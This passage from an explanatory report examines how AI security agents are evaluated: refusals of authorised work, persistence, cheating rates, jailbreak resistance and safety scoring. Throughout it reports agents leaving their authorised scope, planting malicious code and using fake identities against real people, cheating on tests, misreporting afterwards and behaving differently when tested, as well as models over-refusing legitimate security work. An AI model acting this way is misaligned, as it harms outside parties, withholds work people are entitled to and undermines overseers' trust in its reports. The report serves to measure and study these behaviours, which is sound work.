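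The finding about authorisation matters for agents because testers and companies often begin an agent's instructions by stating that it has permission to attack the target. If this statement makes some models more likely to refuse, those models will attempt a smaller share of the tasks on a leaderboard that includes it. After a refusal, a person can rephrase the request, but an agent working alone may stop, or skip a step and report the job as finished.

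### What developers measure

SpaceXAI reports refusals of legitimate work separately from skill. Its internal test, HackerBench, has CTF-style tasks, some benign and some that the company thinks a model should refuse, including harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve either attack or defence. Unlike the CyberGym run, HackerBench tests each model with its normal safeguards in place.

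Grok 4.6 refused 0.0% of the benign tasks and complied with 6.9% of the dual-use requests. Three of the four other models in the comparison also refused no benign tasks, and the fourth refused 1.1%. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful and dual-use requests, while the three models from other companies complied with between 22.8% and 35.7%.

A benign refusal rate of zero does not necessarily contradict Campbell and colleagues' result, because the two studies sort requests differently. The students' prompts were legitimate because of where they came from, but many were worded like attacks. HackerBench could class the same prompts as dual-use and credit a model for refusing them. For a security team whose daily work looks like an attack, the 6.9% is more informative than the zero, because it suggests that Grok 4.6 might decline much of what the team needs.

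SpaceXAI does not give the number of benign tasks. If there were 100, a model with a true refusal rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none. The company also designed the test and uses it to adjust its own safeguards, so Grok may suit these tasks better than other companies' models.

A developer can also sell one model family at several levels of restriction. According to Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, one OpenAI family completed 1.5%, 2.0%, 57.3% or 95.0% of the same prompts, depending on the version and the customer's access level. These figures are second-hand and come from a vendor's blog, but they are consistent with the gap between the two Opus 5.5 entries. A leaderboard therefore needs to state which account the tester used for an attempt rate, just as it needs to state the harness for a pass rate.

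### Low scores without refusals

One possible explanation for a surprisingly low score when the log contains no refusals is that safety training made the model try less hard. David and Gervais (2026) examined this explanation in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* by pairing four open-weight models with less-restricted versions released by third parties. If safety training makes a model hold back, the less-restricted version should do better on security work.

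David and Gervais's 30 tasks used small pieces of code with planted flaws, in an isolated environment. Six tasks covered each of five types of work: locating a flaw, checking whether an attacker could reach it, proving that it could be triggered, verifying a patch and writing a report. Each model attempted every task five times. They also ran the standard version of the larger Gemma model under two extra sets of instructions, for a total of 1,500 recorded runs.

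They then gave all eight models 12 ordinary coding tasks in the same harness, again five times each. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

| Model pair | Security, standard | Security, less restricted | Coding, standard | Coding, less restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
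| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

On the security results alone, both Gemma pairs seem to show safety training suppressing the model's skill, but the logs of both 31B versions contained no refusals and no actions that the researchers classed as suppressed. The less-restricted 31B version succeeded in 21 of 150 runs and the standard version in one. Telling the standard version that the work was authorised and defensive did not help, and it succeeded in none of those 150 runs.

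The coding results make it unlikely that the standard Gemma models did poorly on security because they were holding back. They also failed every ordinary coding run, where there was no reason to hold back, and the less-restricted versions improved even more on coding than on security. The difference between the versions therefore affects their work in this harness generally. Third parties made the less-restricted models, and their changes may have altered more than the models' willingness to comply.

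According to the logs, part of the problem was that the standard 31B model named the relevant function or other program element in only 41% of its security runs, compared with 81% for the less-restricted version. In one run, it opened the right file but wrote a plausible report about the wrong function. That mistake looks like ordinary carelessness, though a reader who saw only the failed result might have suspected reluctance.

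Command formatting explains some of the standard model's trouble, but not the whole gap between it and the less-restricted version. David and Gervais first used a strict harness that accepted commands only in one exact form. On a subset of ten tasks, tool-use errors made the standard 31B model fail in all 50 runs and the less-restricted version fail in one. A more forgiving harness removed these failures, but the standard model still solved nothing, while the less-restricted version's successes rose from 5 to 10.

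In the other two pairs, the less-restricted version did worse than the standard one. Qwen's standard version succeeded in 8 of 150 security runs and its less-restricted version in 3, a difference that could be chance. The less-restricted Llama model failed all 150. Problems with tools caused 124 of those failures, compared with 35 for the standard version. The less-restricted model may have been willing to do everything asked of it, but it could seldom operate the harness.

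David and Gervais set four conditions for blaming a low score on safety training. The less-restricted version of a model must do better than the standard version on the same tasks. The standard version must show more refusals, suppressed actions or omissions specific to security. Its losses must come at steps the security work requires, not from general trouble with planning or tools. Finally, there must be no comparable gap between the two versions on ordinary coding. The Gemma pairs meet the first condition but fail the last, while Qwen and Llama fail the first.

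The experiment cannot rule out that safety training makes these models hold back on the most attack-like work. Of the five task types, proving that a flaw can be triggered is the closest to an actual attack, so it is where a model is most likely to hold back. Neither version of either Gemma model ever succeeded at it, so the results cannot show whether reluctance lowered the success rate.

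## Initiative: how far a model goes on its own

GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to take over Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of a hardened company network. Help Net Security reported that AISI gave its agents only a goal. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A model that was just as willing to start but stopped after an hour would have scored zero.

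Persistence raises scores because hacking is largely a search in which most approaches fail. When Lee and Brumley's harness prompted GPT-5.5 to keep going, for example, the model got further on more flaws. But an agent that keeps looking for another way in may eventually try one that nobody authorised. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that a set-up error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

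To see how the two effects are connected, suppose each new approach has a 10% chance of solving the task within scope, a 2% chance of taking the agent out of scope, and an 88% chance of doing neither. The run ends when the agent solves the task, leaves scope or gives up.

| Agent and task | Solves within scope | Leaves scope |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 3 approaches | 27% | 5% |
| Gives up after 20 approaches | 77% | 15% |
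| Gives up after 20, task impossible within scope | 0% | 33% |
| Gives up after 20, 30% chance of solving per approach | 94% | 6% |

The persistent agent solves nearly three times as many tasks as the agent that gives up early, and goes out of scope nearly three times as often. Most leaderboards record only the solved tasks. A Security's ranking, for instance, did not factor in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's straying from its leads. In the last row, a more skilled agent goes out of scope less often than an equally persistent but weaker one because it finishes sooner.

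### A formula for too little and too much

Psychologists who design exams often use item response theory, which places people and questions on a common scale. Its standard logistic model gives the chance of success as

P(success) = σ(k(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and k is a positive number that sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance always rises with ability, and it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If k is 1, a model succeeds 88% of the time when its ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% of the time when it is two units below.

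*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shape does not suit propensities, because too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. Its example is a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance.

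Their bilogistic model multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A × σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ))

Now θ is the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the interval that suits the task. A is a scaling factor that makes the chance of success exactly 1 at the middle of the interval. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also make the curve steeper for narrow intervals by replacing k with k′ = k + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the interval, and they set A to 1/σ(k′r)². This keeps the chance of success near 50% at both limits, much as in the logistic model.

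Suppose a shop hires an agent to test its website, which connects to a payment company's servers. The agent succeeds if it finds the site's flaws without touching those servers. If the suitable interval runs from −1 to 1 on a scale of initiative from −3 to +3, and k is 1, then r is 1, k′ is about 2.72 and A is about 1.14. If the same website were a sealed practice system, where nothing is out of bounds, the interval would have no upper limit and the formula would reduce to the logistic model with a difficulty of −1.

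| Initiative (θ) | Success on the live website | Success on the practice copy |
|---|---|---|
| −2, gives up quickly | 7% | 27% |
| 0, moderate | 100% | 73% |
| +2, relentless | 7% | 95% |

The numbers are invented, and only the order within each column matters. The moderate agent's 100% comes from the scaling factor, which assumes the agent has all the skill it needs. A leaderboard built on the practice copy would rank the relentless agent first, even though that agent would nearly always fail the job on the live website.

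Putting initiative on a single scale also assumes that agents that persist longer overstep more. The earlier calculation used separate numbers for how many approaches the agent tries and the 2% chance that each takes it out of scope. Training might reduce that chance without making the agent give up sooner. A single scale would poorly describe an agent that works for 40 hours and never leaves the permitted network.

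### Experiments with four propensities

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). They wrote roughly 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each, so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency more than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 rated what range of the propensity each question called for.

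Twelve models answered the questions under seven sets of instructions, ranging from a strong push one way (−3) to a strong push the other way (+3). They also answered once without any of these instructions. For each condition, the researchers found the value of θ that made each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

The models' measured propensities mostly followed the instructions. The correlation between instructed and measured propensity was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 pairings of model and propensity, but only four of those 37 involved introversion. Nemo hardly responded to the instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.12. The models also differed when they had no instructions about a propensity. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, close to the reckless end of the scale, while Nemo was almost neutral at −0.05.

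The team checked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They used 360 reading questions, half of them unanswerable from the accompanying text, and trained a program to predict each model's results from ratings of 18 abilities that each question required. Adding a rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the program's average accuracy by about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding three propensity ratings improved predictions by 0.019 when the program had not seen the benchmark, and by a negligible 0.0015 when it had.

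These gains are small and come from question-and-answer tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they left that for later work. None of their four propensities is initiative, so the shop example illustrates how the formula would apply to security work but is not evidence that it fits.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides a larger set of materials, with rating guides and 8,376 test questions for 28 propensities. The propensities are grouped into survival, needs, personality, influence and values, and the questions involve high-risk settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Initiative is not one of the 28, though risk aversion, need for achievement, self-direction and conformity probably overlap with it.

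The battery has not yet been used to measure any AI system. Its only test checked whether a language model could identify, from a finished question, the interval another model had written it for. Both ends matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both were within one level for 83.2%. Since the scale has only seven levels, an error of one level could change whether an agent is rated suitably persistent or too persistent.

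Each of the battery's intervals also extends to one end of the scale, so a question can detect too little of a tendency or too much, but not both. To measure initiative for the shop, a tester would need tasks with a limit on each side, or a mix of tasks that penalize giving up and tasks that penalize overstepping.

### How often models leave scope

AISI has counted how often models cheat in hacking tests. It defines cheating as breaking the rules or going out of scope to reach the goal by a shortcut or other unintended route. Its examples include searching the internet for solutions, attacking a machine that isn't the target, and probing the test software for the answer. A language model read the full record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat, successful or not. AISI regards the resulting rates as lower bounds because this review may have missed some cases.

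The Decoder reported rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, chance could move a rate by two or three percentage points in either direction. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but most of the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking could be noise.

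These rates, like Dreadnode's 33%, combine acts that differ greatly in seriousness. Looking up a published solution counts the same as attacking the tester's own computers.

Asking a model afterwards what it did is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

### 122 runs with internet access

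A more serious case came to light a week after AISI published those results. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a test that compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

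In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that only people's vigilance had stopped the agents in several cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

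| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough that it would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. Mythos 5's nine runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to leave scope would be.

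The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs, so their clean records are only weak evidence that they take such actions less often.

The test conditions also made these actions more likely. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no solution within scope, much like the impossible task in the earlier calculation. Comparing the models fairly would require knowing how many of each model's runs had this fault. The fault cannot fully explain the actions, because agents also left scope in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

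The rules left some room for misunderstanding too. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deceiving real people. AISI also cannot tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

### Does initiative grow with skill?

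AISI's next experiment does suggest that stronger models overstep more. It tested whether a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. The experiment used a simulation, again with the cyber filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

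Those rates rise with each newer model, but completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures skill independently. On the easier of Irregular's tests against real products, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time and Astra 63%, or 4.5 times as often. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol. If both models had started an attack in 46% of AISI's runs and finished as often as they passed Irregular's tests, Astra would have completed attacks in about 29% of runs and Sol in about 6%, almost exactly what AISI found.

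That match may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different, but it shows that skill alone could explain a gap of this size in completed attacks. AISI also reported that Astra took other unsanctioned actions more often than the two older models, including posting comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. These actions probably take less skill than completing an attack, so Astra may well also have been more inclined to overstep in this simulation.

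Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

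OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results can be correct if Astra learned in training to respect limits in situations like OpenAI's test, but this did not fully carry over to AISI's test.

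Other evidence also suggests that skill does not determine how often models overstep. The cheating rates AISI measured showed no clear trend with capability. Mythos Preview cheated somewhat less often than Opus 4.7, although it was far better at building exploits in Lee and Brumley's tests. AISI concludes that the details of training substantially affect this behaviour.

CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shows large differences in how often models take shortcuts on tasks in general. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5 with verified access came ninth of 48 on CyberBench, so a model can rarely cheat and still be skilled at hacking. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that a plain instruction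 such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating, although it doesn't change the model's skill.

The main counter-evidence comes from tasks that can't be solved honestly. NIST cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of the tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's finding, because a skilled model often finishes a solvable task before it runs out of legitimate approaches. No legitimate approach can complete an impossible task, so the model's skill can only help it find a shortcut.

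The results suggest that initiative is more like a separate trait than a by-product of skill. Training and instructions seem to strongly influence whether a model tries to go beyond its authorised scope, while skill affects how soon it runs out of permitted options and how far an unauthorised attempt gets. Even if the rate of attempts stays the same, the attempts can become more dangerous as models improve because they can get further.

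### How many runs a comparison needs

A tester who wants to compare two models' initiative has to give them the same tasks, instructions and tools, and count attempts separately from completed actions. The number of runs then depends on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, assuming independent runs:

| True rates to tell apart | Runs needed per model |
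|---|---|
| 6.3% and 29.2% | about 40 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 7.8% and 9.1% | about 7,200 |

If AISI ran each model the same number of times, the smallest number of runs that fits both of its supply-chain percentages is 48 per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be enough runs to distinguish those two models, but too few to separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-5.5, because a model with a true rate of 6% would complete no attacks in 48 runs about 5% of the time. To show that a model's rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 runs with no completed attacks.

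The runs also have to give the model a chance to leave scope. After its models broke into outside organisations during hacking tests, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That rate, less than one incident per million transcripts, can't be compared with Mythos 5's nine in 43 runs at AISI, because a transcript can mention a web address even if the model never had a difficult target, an open connection and no filters all at once.

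Felony Bench, a satirical website presented as a benchmark, gives raw counts of "illegal activity" by company, with no denominator. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had eight each, Meta had one, and Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had none. The chart ranks companies from "most illegal" to "least illegal", so a reader who took it seriously might conclude that Google's agents are the best behaved.

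But the site does not record how many runs each company's models had, so Google's count of zero could mean careful models, few risky tests, or incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed. OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI disclosed 15 of the 17 incidents on the list. A company that never investigated its own tests would therefore have a good chance of having no incidents listed.

The counts also depend on what the site treats as one incident. It includes only cases in which an agent affected an outside party, and it lists a single event as several incidents if several parties or kinds of action were involved. Five of OpenAI's eight incidents are the Hugging Face break-in and the related compromises of accounts at four companies. AISI reported 17 actions by Mythos 5, which the site lists as four incidents for Anthropic, and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, which it lists as two. Moonshot scored zero partly because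 the site excludes an incident in which its Kimi K3 model escaped a test environment, since it does not count an escape alone.

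## Safety posture: restraint, safeguards and careful conduct

Felony Bench's zero for Google does not settle whether the company's agents are careful, and measures of safety posture often leave the same doubt.

A single model can also do well on one part of safety posture and badly on the others. Suppose a model refuses when a stranger asks it to attack a hospital, but complies after the stranger tries twenty different approaches. Later, the hospital hires a security firm that uses the same model, and the model crashes the appointment system during the test. The model showed restraint at first, but its safeguards failed under pressure and its conduct during permitted work was careless.

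### Whether a model can attack and whether it would

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* has results that illustrate how skill and restraint combine. Eight models attempted 20 web-hacking tasks on simple dummy pages, five times each, in two versions. In one version, the pages had an obviously local address, and an automated judge counted how often each model found the flaw. In the other, the same pages had the address of a real website, and a judge counted refusals. A utility score combines the two:

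utility = success rate × (1 − refusal rate)

| | Would (refused few tasks) | Would not (refused nearly all) |
|---|---|---|
| Can | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 13% refused, 74% utility | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2: 100% refused, 0% utility |
| Cannot | Nemotron Super 120B: 3% refused, 2% utility | Nova 2 Lite: 99% refused, 0% utility |

A low attack score is evidence of restraint only if the tester knows that the model could have succeeded. If utility were an attack score, three of the four cells would look equally safe, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 held back from something they could do. Nvidia's Nemotron tried almost every task and nearly always failed, often because it wrote malformed commands or stopped too early.

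A high score is not evidence of recklessness either. Every target was a dummy, so Gemini's attacks hurt nobody, and a security team would have wanted the work done. To call the model reckless, a tester would have to show that it attacked something it had good reason to think was off limits. The researchers still see some risk in Gemini's willingness, because the model seemed generally disinclined to refuse and had not recognized that the pages were fake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were wrong to refuse, though their mistake was understandable given the address.

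### When a refusal is right

To count correct refusals, a tester needs a rule for what a model should refuse. The context-based framework, published in June 2026 with the dummy-page results, bases that rule on the target, while the content-based framework, published that February, bases it on the work the model would do.

The context-based framework sorts targets into red, green and yellow. Agents should always refuse to attack red targets, which are government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. They should always agree to attack green ones, such as CTF servers and dummy sites on the user's own computer. All other targets are yellow, and the decision depends on the circumstances. By the framework's own account, most security work is currently yellow.

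Agents should find out what a target is before deciding whether to test it, for example by reading its security certificate and page content, because an address can be misleading. They usually can't check whether the user has permission. Claude Code refused to test a Wikipedia login page for someone who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer. That was the right decision if the person was lying, but an agent that refused every such request couldn't help Wikipedia's real engineers test their site.

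In a harder version of the test, the researchers inserted vulnerable pages into real websites from the four red fields, and the models rarely checked the target. They gave the correct response, which was to recognise the site and refuse, in only 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs, but it had looked into the target first in only 13 of them, so counting refusals alone would greatly overstate how discerning it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused every dummy page, refused none of the real sites.

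The content-based framework comes from Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of the team worked at Irregular, the company whose tests of GPT-6 Astra appear above. They had security experts label a collection of requests while ignoring what the user claimed to want, then revised the labels wherever similar requests seemed to deserve different answers. This produced five ratings:

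- offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out
- offensive risk: how much harm the attack could do
- technical complexity: how much expertise the model's answer would show
- defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve a system's security
- expected frequency for legitimate users: how often defenders ask for this kind of thing

For example, scanning a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit for any it finds contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds targets on the internet and runs the exploit against them, it has carried out most of the attack.

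Linder and colleagues also found that three leading models all refused one version of a request and accepted another that differed only in its opening lines. Both versions asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the logs. The experts rated this work as a meaningful contribution to an attack, with moderate risk, limited defensive benefit and few legitimate users. The framework leaves the final decision to each organisation, which can weigh the ratings by how much risk it accepts.

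The table applies both frameworks to the same three requests.

| Request | Context-based framework | Content-based framework |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's own security staff want a scan of its live patient portal for common flaws | Red: refuse | Small contribution to an attack, clear defensive benefit, common request: probably accept |
| A student wants an exploit for widely used software running on a practice server | Green: accept | Meaningful contribution, since the exploit may work elsewhere: a strict policy could refuse |
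| A user wants to collect passwords from an ordinary company's cloud storage and delete the logs | Yellow: no fixed answer | Few legitimate uses and moderate risk: probably refuse |

The content-based and context-based frameworks would agree on some extreme cases. One of Linder and colleagues' examples is a request to change a hospital's backup power system so that the emergency supply starts late. The content-based framework gives this request the highest risk level, and the context-based one would class the hospital as red.

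Neither framework solves the problem of permission. The context-based one denies help to the hospital's own staff, who may need it most. The content-based one ignores claims of permission, so these could not trigger refusals, as they seemed to when students made requests in Campbell and colleagues' study. But it also ignores admissions of bad intent. Linder and colleagues point out that attackers hide their purpose, which is a good reason to distrust an innocent explanation but not to ignore a confession. They also acknowledge that rating one request at a time misses an attack spread over many small requests, so a provider would need other controls.

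A benchmark that scores refusals has to choose a rule like these, and the choice affects the ranking. A model that refused the hospital scan would gain a point under the context-based rule and probably lose one under the content-based rule.

### Safeguards under pressure

A model that refuses at first may still comply if the user persists. FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, placed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol joint first, with no universal jailbreak found for either. Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, with a universal jailbreak costing under $300, followed by Grok 4.5.

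The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards does not show how useful the model is to someone who has done so. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 commercial models on both, and on hazardous knowledge, for chemical and biological topics. The knowledge score was based on multiple-choice questions. The second score measured how well the model and its provider's filters resisted a series of increasingly insistent requests, and the third measured how usable the harmful content was when the model complied.

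Jin and colleagues argue that each score is misleading by itself. The knowledge score overstates the danger if the model refuses to share what it knows. The resistance score can understate the danger, because a model may refuse nearly everything but give very usable answers to the few requests it accepts. The severity score covers only accepted requests, so it means little without the acceptance rate. Suppose one model complies with 5% of harmful requests and its answers average 80 out of 100 for severity, while another complies with 40% and averages 20. The expected severity per request is 4 for the first model and 8 for the second. But the first may worry a regulator more if a single detailed answer is enough to do serious harm.

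Models with similar knowledge differed widely in resistance, and when the more resistant models complied, their answers were no less usable. The correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence of three separate properties, but 12 models are too few to show it. Even the highest correlation, 0.557, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.86. A cybersecurity trial also found that knowledge and resistance diverged, but it covered only three models.

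The resistance may come from the provider's filter rather than the model. The providers' services silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests in some cases, which Jin and colleagues counted separately from refusals the model wrote. A customer who gets access without that filter might find the model much more compliant. The scores also work better for ranking than as absolute levels. On a 100-point scale, the language model that graded the answers scored resistance 23.8 points higher and harm 18.4 points higher than three human experts did.

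### Combining refusals and answers in one score

A model that refused every request would be impossible to jailbreak, so a ranking based only on jailbreaks would put it first. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tried to avoid this with its Safety Index, launched in December 2026. As Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains, the index gives models harmful and harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It then takes a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests refused, R, and the share of harmless requests answered, C, with more weight on refusals. If the mean is an ordinary arithmetic one, the score is

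S = wR + (1 − w)C, with w greater than one half

Suppose refusals count twice as much as answers, so w is 2/3. A strict model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 60% of the harmless ones scores 80%. A permissive model that refuses 70% of the harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones also scores 80%, though a company with a public chatbot might prefer the strict model and a team of vetted researchers might prefer the permissive one. A model that refuses everything scores 67%, only 13 points less than the other two. A weighted harmonic mean, which drops sharply when either part is low, would give that model zero.

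The index combines five evaluations. One tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used against them. Another is adapted from Scale AI's *Fortress*, which has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless one. *Fortress* gives each model a risk score for harmful content and a separate score for over-refusal. It ranks models by risk, so an overcautious model can still come first, but the over-refusal score appears in brackets beside the result.

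Artificial Analysis limited the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the right answer to each request clearer, but it also means the index probably isn't much help in judging how models handle requests like the hospital scan, where the two frameworks disagree. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the index incorporates a list of risks developed by Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which make AI models.

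Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their developers' services, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models locally without a safety classifier. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker would face. The comparison is fair for that purpose, but a company that puts its own filter around an open-weight model could get a better result than the index suggests.

### Whether safety is a single quantity

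A combined score is easier to defend if its parts tend to rise and fall together. In August 2026, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) examined this with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Each model answered each of the 5,255 questions once, and 5,067 of the questions were usable.

They used the logistic formula from the discussion of initiative, with θ now standing for how strongly a model shows whatever the benchmark rewards. Each question had its own difficulty and steepness, and steepness varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Fitting the formula to each benchmark gave every model eight values of θ.

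The team then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between scores. This step used the 134 models that had a valid score for every question. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were graded |
|---|---|---|
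| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison model, a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards answers to harmless requests that look harmful, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusals of harmful ones. Models that scored high on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score low on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer can therefore raise a model's average by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose this adds 10 points on each of the three benchmarks that reward strictness and subtracts 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. The average over all eight benchmarks rises by 2.5 points, although the model may be no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

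Correlations of this size leave roughly half of the differences between models on OR-Bench-Hard unexplained, so some models are strict without refusing as many harmless requests as others do. A buyer would probably want those models, but an average doesn't show which ones they are.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are less sure about the number of factors. Three factors passed their test of fit and two did not, but another standard test pointed to three factors in one version and two in the other. They say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three, and that their names for the factors are summaries, not validated constructs.

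The grading methods also give reason to doubt the contextual-harm factor. It comes from only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which are also the only two graded by matching set phrases. The factor might therefore reflect how models word their refusals as much as how they judge harm. Berriche and colleagues show how much a grading program can affect a score. The case against a single safety score is stronger, because it rests mainly on the conflict between benchmarks graded by language models.

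All eight benchmarks grade written answers, so they reveal little about how agents behave. Gray Swan's tracker tests agents, and its results also vary by the kind of safety measured. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was best at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material it read, following them 2.3% of the time. On a test of cheating to get a good score, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, so Argon ranked eighth at best, if it was included.

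A model may also behave more cautiously when it detects that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as careful as possible. The formula predicts which questions a model should pass at its general level, so it can flag a model that passes hard questions but fails easy ones. This check caught 90% of the runs in which a model was extra careful about only one type of harm. It caught only 35% of the runs in which a model was extra careful about everything, because such a model looks much like one that is always strict. Comparing the model's score with its earlier scores caught 84% of those runs. The team warns that a model trained to hide the change might be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

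### Careful conduct during permitted work

Even from a perfect record of refusals, a water company could not tell whether an agent will keep the plant running while testing it. Ho measured this directly in the Stanford course project. The agents had 30 minutes per target, and all four models had the same objective and rules.

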